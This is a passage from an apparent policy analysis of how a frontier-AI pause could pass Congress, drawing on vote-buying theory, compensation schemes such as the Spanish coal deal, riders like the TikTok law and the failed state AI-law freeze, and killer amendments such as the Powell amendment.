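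### Why a bare majority can cost more

Buying the seven cheapest votes works if nobody else is buying. Earlier theorists of coalitions and vote buying mostly predicted or assumed that the winners would stop at the smallest number of votes needed to win, since each extra vote adds to the cost. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) showed that this is generally wrong when two sides bid for votes in turn and the losing side always gets a last chance to break up the winner's coalition.

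To see why, suppose a rival, such as a group of companies, would spend up to 12 points to stop the pause. Assume for simplicity that the 53 supporters can't be tempted. With exactly 60 votes, the rival has to win back only one recruit, so advocates must pay each of the seven an extra 12 points to keep the rival from outbidding them. That costs 84 points on top of the original 16. If advocates recruit an eighth, the rival has to win back two, so an extra 6 points each is enough. The eighth vote costs 4 points by itself, but it cuts the extra payments from 84 points to 48.

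| Votes secured | Recruits the rival must win back | Extra payment per recruit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 12 | 100 |
| 61 | 2 | 6 | 68 |
| 62 | 3 | 4 | 61 |
| 63 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| 64 | 5 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

The cheapest coalition has 63 votes and costs 60 points, compared with 100 points for a bare 60 votes. Each senator beyond the 63rd dislikes the pause so much that the extra safety isn't worth the price. If the rival's budget doubles to 24 points, the cheapest coalition grows to 64 votes and costs about 89 points.

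Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out exactly when it is cheapest to buy a bare majority and when it is cheapest to buy a unanimous coalition, and showed that Groseclose and Snyder had misstated one of their conditions for a bare majority. In their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, Groseclose and Snyder (2000) agreed and explained that the condition does hold if the winning buyer leaves at least one member of the coalition unpaid. The example above meets that requirement because the 53 supporters receive nothing. If lobbyists could tempt the weaker supporters, advocates would have to pay some of them too.

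A pause on frontier AI would certainly attract a rival buyer. Industrial Info Resources cites a data center watchdog group's count of at least $65 million in political spending by AI-related committees, and companies that expect to lose trillions of dollars in value could spend far more. They would also move last, as the model assumes. A bill's benefits are public once its text is, and opponents can keep lobbying until the roll call and then work for repeal. A package designed to win exactly 60 votes would therefore probably fail.

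### Coal in Spain and Germany

Spain provides the best measurement of how a side payment affects the politics of a restriction. In October 2018 its new Socialist government agreed with coal companies, unions and provincial governments to close 28 mines by the end of 2019. The government promised €250 million in support and investment through 2027. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners got €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and access to retraining. Mining towns got money for new businesses and for restoring the land. About 1,700 people stood to lose their jobs, so the package came to roughly €150,000 per worker, though part of it went to the towns.

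The government called an election for April 2019, soon after the agreement became law. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) compares 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces, using the results of every general election since 2008. The Socialist vote share rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities than in the others. The gain was small, but governments normally lose votes when they close a town's main industry. The paper cites earlier research by Rickard, who found that governing parties lost 1.6 points in Spanish municipalities where an employer had moved jobs abroad.

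The gain was no larger in municipalities where miners made up more of the population, so payments to individual miners probably don't explain it. It was larger in Asturias, where 31 percent of mining workers belonged to a union, than in the other two provinces, where about 20 percent did. Union officials had held assemblies in the mining areas to explain the deal, and they endorsed the Socialists shortly before the election. Bolet and colleagues infer that the unions persuaded the wider community. This part of the evidence is weaker because it compares one province with two others, and Asturias may differ from them in other ways.

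Spain also gave up little by closing the mines. The European Union had allowed it to subsidize uncompetitive mines only if they shut by the end of 2018, so the unions were bargaining over an industry with little future. The Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in* reports that coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3 percent in 2018 to 2.8 percent in 2022. Bolet and colleagues expect similar deals to work best where the industry is already weak, producers and unions are well organized, a left-wing party with union ties governs, and the government can afford the cost. AI is a growing industry in a country where, as they note, unions and parties have no strong organizational links. Its companies could reasonably refuse terms that Spanish coal companies accepted.

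Germany had a larger coal industry and paid much more for a slower exit. In 2020 its parliament passed a law to end coal power by 2038 at the latest, along with a law promising tens of billions of euros to the mining regions. The government also compensated the companies that owned the lignite plants. A commission of industry, union, environmental and regional representatives had negotiated the outline beforehand. The late end date was part of the compromise, and many environmental groups thought it conceded too much. Supporters of an AI pause would find it hard to offer a similar delay. If they believe that companies may soon build systems nobody can control, a pause that starts many years from now gives up most of what they wanted.

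### Payments that undo the restriction

Arms control is a closer parallel for security officials. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 barred nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, made their support conditional on four safeguards: an extensive program of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing and better detection of other countries' tests. President Kennedy accepted these conditions, and the Senate approved the treaty comfortably.

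The safeguards won the consent of people who could probably have stopped the treaty, but also preserved much of what its supporters hoped to end. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before. Radioactive fallout still declined sharply, so the treaty achieved one of its main purposes. In an AI pause, the equivalent bargain might exempt military laboratories or keep a government project ready to resume training at short notice. That could satisfy security officials, but the exempt laboratories could build the systems the pause is meant to prevent.

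Better detection was a different sort of safeguard because it both reassured the military and made the treaty easier to enforce. An AI package could do the same by funding ways to monitor chips and data centers abroad. Such a program would benefit both security officials who fear secret Chinese training runs and pause supporters who want the rules enforced.

The climate bill that Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey sponsored in 2009 separated payment from restriction in another way. It would have set a falling cap on US greenhouse gas emissions and required polluters to hold an allowance for each ton. The sponsors planned to give most of the allowances away in the early years, largely to electricity distributors and heavy industry. The government would have given up the money it could have earned by selling them, but the cap would have stayed the same, since a free allowance permits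 no more pollution than a purchased one. The bill would also have let polluters exceed the cap by paying for emission cuts elsewhere, which could have weakened the restriction if those cuts were not real.

The House narrowly passed the bill, and the free allowances may well have been necessary there. They were not enough in the Senate, which never voted on the bill, although a recession and the fight over health care also made 2010 a bad year for climate legislation. Regulators who capped the computing power used for AI training could likewise give existing companies free permits, but a complete halt would leave them no permits to give.

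### Payments that recipients doubt or never notice

A vote for a pause takes effect at once, but the benefits promised in exchange may take ten years to arrive. The Obama administration faced this problem with New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. To win Republican votes, it promised large increases in spending over the next decade to modernize the US nuclear weapons complex. The Senate approved the treaty. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had pressed hardest for the money, voted against it, but both Republican senators from Tennessee, which has a major nuclear weapons plant, voted for it. This suggests that the most prominent opponent is not always the one to win over with spending, though nobody can be sure how the Tennessee senators would have voted without the money.

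Congress soon gave the program less than the administration had promised, and some Republicans complained that the deal had broken down. A treaty can bind a country for years, but Congress decides on most spending every year. A construction union that gives up data center work for a promise of public works has the same reason for doubt. Advocates can reduce that doubt by paying early, or by using spending that continues unless Congress votes to stop it. But recipients who already have the money may turn against the pause.

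Even when compensation arrives, it may change few minds. Canada introduced a federal carbon tax in 2019 in provinces without an adequate policy of their own, and returned the revenue to households as a tax credit. About 80 percent of households got back more than they paid. Political scientists surveyed residents of five provinces five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the rebates arrived. In Ontario, support for carbon pricing ended within two percentage points of where it began. In Saskatchewan, it rose by five points, to 32 percent. Right after the rebates went out, only 55 percent of Ontario residents knew they had received one.

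The researchers then showed half of their respondents in those two provinces a mock tax form with their own rebate on it. Seeing the form did not change support for the tax, but it made people more likely to think that the tax cost them more than they got back, which was false for most of them. This shift was concentrated among Conservative voters. Switzerland has paid a similar rebate for longer, as a discount on health insurance, yet 85 percent of Swiss respondents did not know they received it. Telling them raised support for the existing tax modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not raise support for a higher tax.

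These experiments tested information about rebates, and both countries hid the money inside a bill or a tax return. The Swiss payment was also only about five francs a month. A large and visible benefit, such as the citizen's dividend in Plan A, might do better. The Spanish government paid a small group that knew what it was losing, and unions explained the deal in person. The Canadian government paid millions of people small sums while the opposition told them they were being cheated. Still, advocates who need seven senators would probably do better with the Spanish approach, provided the people they pay live in those senators' states.

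### Which losers a government could compensate

Construction workers are the easiest group to compensate. An electrician can work on a power line, a hospital or a data center, so a public building program could replace most of the work lost to a halt on data centers. Host towns are nearly as easy, because their main gain is money, which a federal grant could replace. In Boondoggle's *The Cult of Data Centers*, a critic of the industry concedes that the extra property tax revenue is usually real.

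Deciding which projects qualify for payment would be difficult. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported JPMorgan's estimate that builders have not started on 60 percent of the data center capacity due in 2027. Goldman Sachs expects only about half of the capacity due by 2028 to open on time. A program that paid for every planned data center would pay for many that nobody was going to build, and companies that expected the program would announce more. Paying only for sites where work has begun would avoid most of this, but it would disappoint towns that had counted on projects not yet started.

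Hyperscalers might need little compensation if the pause let them keep serving customers. Chipmakers would lose an estimated $4.5 trillion in market value at first. Governments could compensate them by buying chips, but that would add to the computing power that a pause is meant to limit. These purchases could work only if regulators made sure that nobody used the chips to train stronger models.

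Frontier AI companies would lose about $2 trillion in the same estimate, more than any plausible program could repay in cash. They might accept other benefits, such as protection from being overtaken. A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up, as the analyst Dan Ives pointed out when Amodei made his call, but a pause that binds every competitor would not. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly backed the call, which suggests that the heads of leading companies see some value in slowing together. But a US-only pause wouldn't protect them from Chinese competitors, and any pause would postpone the growth their shareholders paid for.

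Taiwan and South Korea would lose heavily from a pause but have no votes in Congress, so a domestic bill can pass without paying them. An international agreement would need their help, since they make much of the AI hardware.

Patients may be impossible to compensate. Some opponents of a pause object mainly because they think people alive now would die while medical progress was delayed. A package could fund medical research that doesn't depend on more capable frontier models. That might bring some treatments forward, but it could not compensate someone who dies before a treatment arrives.

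## Attaching a measure to a bill that must pass

A legislator may accept a pause without getting anything in return if it is part of a bill that the legislator is unwilling to defeat. Congress considers a few such bills every year, including the spending bills that keep the government open and the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. People in Washington call them must-pass bills because most members want to avoid the consequences of their failing. Many are also omnibus bills, which combine separate subjects in a single vote. A provision added to such a bill that has little to do with its main subject is called a rider.

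### One vote on the whole

Suppose passing the defense bill is worth 10 points to a senator and a pause is worth −4. A bill containing both is worth 6, so the senator votes yes. If all 100 senators had these preferences, the Senate would pass the pause even though every senator opposed it.

This works only if the senators would lose less from the pause than the 10 points they would lose if the bill failed. It also requires that nobody can force a separate vote on removing the pause, because all 100 would vote to remove it.

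The 10 points depend on what happens if the bill fails. When an ordinary bill fails, the law stays as it was. When a spending bill fails, agencies run out of money and close, and even a senator who dislikes much of the bill may consider that worse than passing it. Ryan and Minkoff give this as the reason spending bills can carry measures that would be unlikely to pass by themselves. They measured how much policy Congress puts into its spending laws and found more when the House and Senate were further apart. The House has a rule against changing policy in spending bills, but the Congressional Research Service's *Examples of Legislative Provisions in Annual Appropriations Acts* explains that the rule covers only general appropriations bills, which the House does not consider stopgap spending bills to be.

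Party leaders mostly decide whether anyone can force a separate vote. *Hitching a Ride* (Krutz 2001), the first systematic study of omnibus bills in Congress, describes leaders who assemble the text, sometimes without the usual committees, and then have members accept or reject the whole bill. Members also get little time to read it. Senator Robert Byrd told a reporter that "only God knows what's in this monstrosity" about the 1998 omnibus spending bill. Senator John McCain complained that its text became available only the day before the final vote, with parts scattered around the Republican cloakroom.

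Negotiators can also change a bill after both chambers have voted. When the House and Senate pass different versions, a conference committee of members from each writes a single text. *Tricameral Legislating* (Grossman, 2006) found that these committees increasingly add provisions that neither chamber passed and remove provisions that both did, and that Congress almost always approves the result. A measure that gets into one chamber's version may therefore still not become law. *NDAA a magnet for far-reaching amendments* (Roll Call, 2022) reported that many of the dozens of unrelated amendments House members proposed for the 2022 defense bill could disappear in closed-door talks.

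### How many bills become law this way

Krutz examined the 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994. Leaders put 511 of them, or 16 percent, inside omnibus bills. Of those, 98 percent became law, compared with 28 percent of the rest. Health was the most common subject, with 66 bills, partly because about 22 committees have a claim to health policy and an omnibus bill lets leaders bypass them. Similarly, a 1982 airport program would have had to go through nine committees, so Senate leaders added it to a popular tax bill.

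The gap between 98 and 28 percent overstates what attachment does for a typical bill, because leaders choose what to attach and have no reason to include a measure they think will defeat the whole omnibus bill. Krutz found that leaders often used omnibus bills to pass measures that faced opposition. Other things equal, a bill with a 50 percent chance of being attached would have had about an 80 percent chance if members of Congress opposed it, and 89 percent if the president did. President Reagan, for example, promised to veto a bill renewing the Small Business Administration, which he wanted to abolish. Congress put the renewal into an omnibus bill that also contained things he wanted, and he signed it.

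But leaders tended to leave out prominent bills. By the same measure, a one-standard-deviation increase in a bill's prominence cut an even chance of attachment to about 6 percent, the largest effect Krutz found. His explanation is that members tolerate omnibus bills only while leaders use them for lesser matters. Members want a say on big questions, and leaders who deny them one risk losing their positions. This suggests leaders would be reluctant to attach a pause, though the measure of prominence is imperfect. Krutz used the amount of space the yearbook *CQ Almanac* gave each bill, and a bill may have received less space because it had been attached to a larger one.

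*More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) used text-matching methods similar to plagiarism detection to find whole bills that Congress had enacted as provisions of other laws. The researchers call these bills hitchhikers. Their summary for LegBranch, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, reports that over two decades about half of all the bills that became law did so as hitchhikers. More Senate bills passed inside House bills than by themselves. Sponsors of hitchhikers were more often ordinary members and members of the minority party, who rarely get floor time for their own bills. The extreme case is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which began as a seven-page bill about mortgage help for service members and grew to about 900 pages. It included many provisions that Republicans had first proposed, though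 no Republican voted for it.

The practice has kept growing. In *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, Volden, Wiseman and colleagues studied 30 years of laws and found that more bills now become law as part of other bills than on their own. In *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, Volden and Wiseman (2024) tracked the roughly 550 Senate bills that got past committee in each Congress.

| What happened to the bill | 2017–2019 | 2019–2021 | 2021–2023 |
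|---|---|---|---|
| Became law alone | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| Became law inside another bill | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| Passed the Senate but did not become law | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Died in the Senate | 49% | 44% | 37% |

These figures show fewer hitchhikers than the other studies do, probably because they leave out bills that never got past a committee, whose text can still end up in a spending law. The share of House-passed bills that became law on their own was 28 percent in all three Congresses, while the share that became law inside other bills rose from 7 to 12 percent. So attachment seems to have added to what Congress enacts without replacing ordinary laws, at least for House bills.

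Most riders are probably uncontroversial, and their sponsors lack only floor time. Others have real opponents. *Why NDAA is much bigger than just defense budget*, by the government watchdog POGO, describes a land swap that opened a site sacred to Native Americans to mining, and says it survived because senators put it in the defense bill. A master's thesis by Kellogg (2026), *Frankenstein's bills*, argues that legislators do this on purpose, since voters watch a bill's title and main provisions while interest groups watch the rest. That explains why a land swap can pass quietly, but it also implies that a rider is hardest to hide from organized interests, such as the AI companies that would fight a pause.

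### Rules that keep unrelated matter out

A process called reconciliation lets some budget bills pass the Senate without 60 votes. The Byrd rule bars provisions from these bills if they affect the budget only incidentally or not at all. Any senator can object to a provision under this rule, and the Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser, judges the objection. Overruling that judgment takes 60 votes.

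Drafters get around the rule by using taxes or payments in place of commands. In 2017 Republicans could not use reconciliation to repeal the legal requirement to have health insurance, so they reduced the penalty for ignoring it to zero. Supporters of a pause could similarly propose a tax on very large training runs. A moderate tax would raise money and might be allowed, but companies could pay it and keep training. A tax high enough to stop training would raise almost nothing, and senators could argue that its effect on the budget was incidental.

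More than 40 state constitutions go further and limit each bill to a single subject. Courts can strike down a law that breaks this rule, even years after it passes. In 2023 Missouri's supreme court threw out an entire law because legislators had added a ban on sleeping on state-owned land to a bill about local governments. But "subject" is a vague term, and courts differ in how they read it. The economist John Matsusaka and the law professor Richard Hasen studied challenges under this rule to ballot initiatives, which many states also limit to one subject. In states whose courts enforced the rule aggressively, judges upheld 83 percent of the initiatives that their party would probably like and 42 percent of those it would probably dislike. The judges' politics mattered much less in states with restrained courts.

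It is less clear whether the rules reduce vote trading, because legislators can still trade votes across separate bills, though they risk broken promises. A court would more readily accept a state halt on data centers joined to aid for the towns that lose projects than one buried in a school funding bill.

### The TikTok law

Congress recently considered two technology measures as parts of larger bills, and only one became law. The first concerned TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance and used by about 170 million Americans. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 for a bill that gave ByteDance about six months to sell the app. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies would have to drop TikTok. The company prompted its users to call their representatives, and the flood of calls seems to have strengthened support for the bill.

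The bill then stalled in the Senate. Maria Cantwell, chair of the committee responsible for it, wanted changes that would help it survive in court, and the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, did not promise a vote. Senators could have left it there for the rest of the year.

Meanwhile the House speaker, Mike Johnson, was trying to pass military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, although many in his party opposed the money for Ukraine. In April he divided the aid into three bills and put the TikTok measure in a fourth, along with sanctions on Iran and a plan to seize Russian assets. ByteDance would now have nine months to sell, which moved the deadline past the November election, and the president could add three more. Cantwell endorsed the longer deadline. The House voted on the four bills separately, then sent them to the Senate as one. Senate leaders allowed no amendments. The package passed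 79 to 18, and President Biden signed it the next day.

House members could vote on each part of the package separately, while senators had to accept or reject all of it. Many senators wanted the Ukraine aid urgently after months of delay, and voting no because of the TikTok measure would have delayed it again. Given its large House majority and the president's support, the TikTok measure probably would have passed the Senate on its own if leaders had given it floor time. The package helped more by getting the measure to a vote than by adding supporters.

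The law did not work as written even after the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration arranged for investors to take over TikTok's US business.

### The freeze on state AI laws

The second measure would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. The measure was nearly the opposite of an AI pause, since it would have halted regulation, not development, but it shows what can happen to a contested AI rider.

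House Republicans put the freeze in the large tax and spending bill they were moving through reconciliation, and the House passed the bill by one vote in May 2025. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted yes, said afterward that she had not known the freeze was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

In the Senate the freeze had to satisfy the Byrd rule, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote it to require states that wanted certain federal broadband funds to stop enforcing their AI laws. The original fund held more than $42 billion, but after questions from the parliamentarian, the condition covered only $500 million in new money. This made the freeze easier to defend under the rules, but it also made it easier for states to refuse.

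By then, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and several Republican senators had objected to the freeze. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and expected no Democratic votes, so they could lose only three of their own members on the bill. Cruz negotiated with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. They agreed on a five-year freeze with exceptions for such laws and for laws protecting children, as long as those laws did not burden AI systems too much. Critics said that condition would nullify the exceptions. A day later, Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the freeze.

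The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. The margin makes the freeze look more unpopular than it was, because Cruz's side expected to lose once Blackburn withdrew, and Cruz himself voted to remove the provision. The bill then passed without the freeze, with the vice president breaking a tie.

Supporters of preemption soon looked for another bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were circulating new preemption language, which they hoped to put in the annual defense bill. A technology lobbyist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025) called that bill "the last train leaving the station in 2025". The final defense bill left preemption out. On December 11, Trump instead signed an executive order that set up a task force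 to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money.

Since then the effort has continued through documents that are not laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. EPIC replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, and no court has settled the matter.

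Legislators have also tried bills about AI alone. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its freeze on state laws, which had shrunk from ten years to three, covered laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The draft would also have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, a modest attempt to add something many members want. In July a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, took over part of the draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It offers limited preemption in exchange for federal rules on the most advanced models.

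By the end of November 2026, Congress had enacted none of this. Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to let states keep any law that protects people more than federal law does, and Democrats will control the House from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences among state laws.

### What separated the two

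Both measures were prominent by the time the Senate voted, and both had wealthy companies on one side. TikTok was among the best-known products in the country, and its owner lobbied hard against the law. So even if Krutz is right that leaders usually avoid attaching prominent measures to larger bills, publicity and a rich opponent do not always stop a measure from passing that way.

The TikTok measure had already passed one chamber by a large majority, but the freeze had never passed a vote on its own. The freeze got through the House partly because some members had not read it, and it lost support as more members noticed it. The Senate then had weeks to notice it. Staff can now have a language model search a thousand-page bill in minutes, so hiding a provision is harder than it was in 1998.

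The procedures also differed. Senate leaders blocked amendments to the aid package, while reconciliation lets senators offer unlimited amendments at the end of debate, and a simple majority can remove a provision. A rider that most senators oppose is therefore much safer in a bill like the aid package, though such a bill needs 60 votes to get through the Senate.

Finally, the leaders who controlled the aid package had no reason to fear the TikTok measure. It fit the rest of the package, which dealt with rival powers, and may have made the aid easier for some Republicans to support. Republican leaders were better off without the freeze because it threatened to cost them votes on a tax bill they could barely pass.

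### Whether a pause could travel this way

Suppose most senators supported a pause, but leaders would not schedule it or opponents were blocking it with the 60-vote rule. The pause would then be in roughly the same position as the TikTok bill. A must-pass bill could carry it, and many of its opponents would still vote for the whole bill. A pause with only minority support would be closer to the freeze, and leaders would have to give something up to protect it from removal.

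A pause would also face stronger opponents than the TikTok law did. ByteDance was a foreign company, and its American competitors stood to gain from its removal. The companies that train frontier AI are American, make up a large part of the stock market and employ lobbyists who would hear about a pause before the text was public. They could then tell committee chairs that a defense bill containing it would fail. If enough members believed them, the bill would no longer be must-pass until Congress removed the pause. Even a president may not be able to add a rider that congressional leaders don't want. In 2020 Trump vetoed the defense bill partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode the veto.

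Narrower AI measures fit more easily into must-pass bills. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to include limits on military AI in the 2027 defense bill, where the subject belongs. Money for monitoring chips abroad would fit there too. Most positive programs also involve spending, so they fit in spending bills.

Congress has used a must-pass bill to block a technology before. Since late 2015, its annual spending laws have barred the Food and Drug Administration from using money to review trials that involve human embryos with inheritable genetic changes. Researchers need the agency's permission for such trials, so the restriction works as a national ban. Congress has kept renewing it. Few companies were trying to sell the technology, which made the restriction easy to accept.

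The same method would not stop frontier AI training today, because companies do not need federal permission to train a model. Cutting off an agency's money would stop only government projects and whatever depends on federal permits, such as data centers on federal land. If Congress first required a license for the largest training runs, one line in a spending bill could stop new licenses for a year at a time. But companies would foresee this and fight the licensing bill with that in mind.

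## Additions that lose more votes than they gain

An addition can defeat a bill that would have passed without it. Suppose a bill needs T votes and would get Y by itself, and an addition gains g votes but loses l. The addition defeats the bill if Y is at least T but Y + g − l is below T. The table gives four invented examples for a bill that needs 60 votes.

| Y | g | l | Votes with the addition | Effect of the addition |
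|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 3 | 8 | 57 | Kills the bill |
| 68 | 3 | 8 | 63 | Loses votes, but the bill passes |
| 53 | 3 | 8 | 48 | Loses votes, but the bill would have failed anyway |
| 53 | 5 | 1 | 57 | Gains votes, but too few |

Three of these bills fail with the addition included, but it causes only one of the failures. The public record of a defeat usually contains only the final vote total. Legislators seldom vote on the same bill both with and without an addition, so anyone who blames the addition is guessing how the bill would have done without it.

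An addition can lose the votes of legislators who find it offensive, think it costs too much, or see it as the other party's project. It may also give a committee chair who had no say over the original bill the power to block the whole bill. Opponents may find the addition easier to attack than the bill's main purpose, and their attacks can lower public support.

### How often an amendment kills a bill

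Political scientists have studied this question mostly through killer amendments, which legislators add during debate and which defeat a bill that would otherwise have passed. For this to happen, a majority must prefer the bill to no law, a majority must prefer the amended bill to the original, and a majority must prefer no law to the amended bill.

Those majorities can coexist only in a cycle like the one in the three-bloc chamber. There, an amendment removing the pause would be a killer amendment, because B and C could pass it and A and C would then defeat the program that remained. B could avoid this by voting against an amendment it liked. If legislators always looked ahead in this way, killer amendments would never work.

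Jenkins and Munger (2003), in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, argue that some killer amendments work anyway because a vote against a popular amendment can be impossible to explain at home. Voters see that their representative opposed something they care about, and few will follow an argument about the order of votes. Jenkins and Munger added two cases from Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, to three that scholars had already proposed, and all five amendments concerned race.

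Systematic searches have found few other cases. Wilkerson (1999), in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, traced 76 amendments from 1993 to 1996 that members of Congress had called killer amendments. He could not attribute any bill's defeat to them.

*In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, a 2006 working paper by Finocchiaro and Jenkins, covers every House roll call from 1953 to 2004. The House defeated 134 measures on final passage in those years. Members had first adopted an amendment by recorded vote in only 26 of those cases.

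Finocchiaro and Jenkins then checked whether voting on these 26 had the pattern a killer amendment should produce. They used NOMINATE scores, which place each member on a two-dimensional map based on their voting record. A killer amendment brings a second issue into the debate, so the final vote should divide members along both dimensions. The map should predict the vote on the amendment less well, since some members will vote against their preferences to save the bill. The line separating yes votes from no votes should also have a different angle on the amendment than on the final vote. Eight cases fit this pattern. After reading press accounts and floor debates, they concluded that at most five were real killer amendments, under 4 percent of the defeats.

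One of the five closely resembles a worker program attached to an AI pause. In 1974 the House considered changes to the federal sugar program. Members added provisions to raise sugar workers' pay, one of them by 244 votes to 143, and then defeated the bill by 209 to 175. It would have passed if 18 members had switched from no to yes. Accounts from the time suggest that the labor provisions lost the bill some Republican votes. The House liked the worker benefits better than the bill itself, so their popularity did not show whether they would help it pass.

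The low count is only partly reassuring. All the likely cases date from before the mid-1980s, after which House leaders tightened their control over which amendments reach the floor, while the Senate's controls remain much weaker. The method also misses any bill that leaders never scheduled because they feared a hostile amendment. And it is little help in judging provisions that sponsors include from the start, because these get no separate vote. Sponsors choose such provisions to win support, so they should do less damage on average than an opponent's amendment, but sponsors can misjudge.

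### The Powell amendment

The best-known example is from 1956, when the House was debating federal money for school construction. Representative Adam Clayton Powell of New York proposed denying the money to any state that defied the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling that segregated schools were unconstitutional. The House adopted his amendment by 225 to 192 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*), then defeated the bill by 224 to 194.

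In the political scientist William Riker's account, the amendment split the bill's supporters. Some southern Democrats wanted the school money but would not vote for a bill that enforced desegregation. Some opponents of federal aid voted for the amendment and then against the bill.

The account depends on Y. With 418 members voting, the bill needed 210 votes and was 16 short, so the amendment caused its defeat only if it lost the bill at least 16 more votes than it gained. Several later researchers, including Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers, doubted that enough southern Democrats had ever supported the bill. Then Evans and colleagues found the party's whip counts, the private tallies of how members intend to vote. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that these list enough southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the bill to have passed easily without the amendment.

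A vote a year later suggests that the 1956 school bill might have failed even without its anti-segregation amendment. In 1957 the House rejected an anti-segregation amendment to a new school bill and then killed the bill anyway, according to Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*. The whip counts are better evidence about 1956, because a newly elected House was voting on a different bill in 1957. But members who lean toward yes don't always vote yes, and after half a century of study we can still say only that the 1956 amendment, the most famous killer amendment, probably killed its bill.

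Powell's supporters also had reason not to regret the result, because without the amendment the bill would have paid for segregated schools. Someone who thinks a pause would be unjust without help for the workers it displaces could likewise accept a lower chance of passing it to include that help.

### Additions that opponents ask for

People who want an addition may still vote against the bill once it is in. In 1983 the House attached a ban on abortion coverage to a spending bill for the Treasury and other agencies. Finocchiaro and Jenkins count the ban among their likely killer amendments. Some liberal Democrats withdrew their support for the bill because of it, while Republicans opposed the bill as firmly as before. In terms of the test, l was large and g was close to zero.

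Supporters of the 1998 tobacco bill made the same mistake after the majority leader had encouraged it. The bill grew out of a 1997 deal in which cigarette companies agreed to pay 40 states about $369 billion over 25 years and to advertise less, in exchange for immunity from most lawsuits. Congress had to approve the deal, and the committee led by Senator John McCain, a Republican, voted 19 to 1 for a much tougher version. It raised the payments to $516 billion, added a tax of $1.10 a pack, and replaced immunity with a yearly limit on what the companies would pay in lawsuits.

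The companies withdrew their support and began an advertising campaign against the bill that cost at least $40 million. In May, after they had withdrawn, the Senate voted 61 to 37 to keep alive an amendment removing the limit on lawsuit payments, which was the bill's concession to the industry. California Healthline's *TOBACCO* called the limit a linchpin of the bill.

To gain Republican votes, the bill's sponsors accepted two more additions, a tax cut for married couples who paid more than they would have as single people and $3 billion for fighting illegal drugs. Time's *Up in Smoke* reports that Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, told them the bill would have a much better chance if they allowed both. He had called the anti-drug money essential to passage. The Senate adopted the two amendments on June 9 and 10. Some of the money for the tax cut came from revenue the bill had earmarked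 for other uses, and public health groups complained that the amendments took funds from preventing teenage smoking.

On June 17 a motion to end debate got 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed. A motion to waive a budget rule that the bill broke then failed on a vote of 53 to 46, which sent the bill back to committee. Conservatives who had insisted on the tax cut and the drug money now objected to the bill's cost.

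The additions look more like an excuse for the bill's defeat than its cause. Time's account of the private meetings gives other reasons. A poll that the tobacco industry partly paid for found voters against the bill by 57 to 34 percent. Senator Mitch McConnell told Lott that Republican candidates could safely oppose it, and that the industry had promised advertisements defending senators who did. McCain pleaded with his colleagues that "this has become a Republican bill", and Lott told him they were killing it. Afterward Lott said the Senate had lost sight of the original cause, and Senator Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, accused Republicans of loading up the bill so that they could oppose it.

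Motions to end debate got 42 votes on June 9 and 43 on June 11, after the Senate had adopted the tax cut and the drug money. Another got 57 on June 17. Early motions to end debate understate support, since some senators want more time for amendments. Still, these votes show no sign that the additions drove senators away.

The June additions did make the bill easier to attack. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* describes a measure so complex that it affected doctors, retailers, farmers, trial lawyers and 46 million smokers, and critics could plausibly call it a tax-and-spend proposal. But the committee's version already contained the taxes and most of the spending, and the industry was running its advertisements before June.

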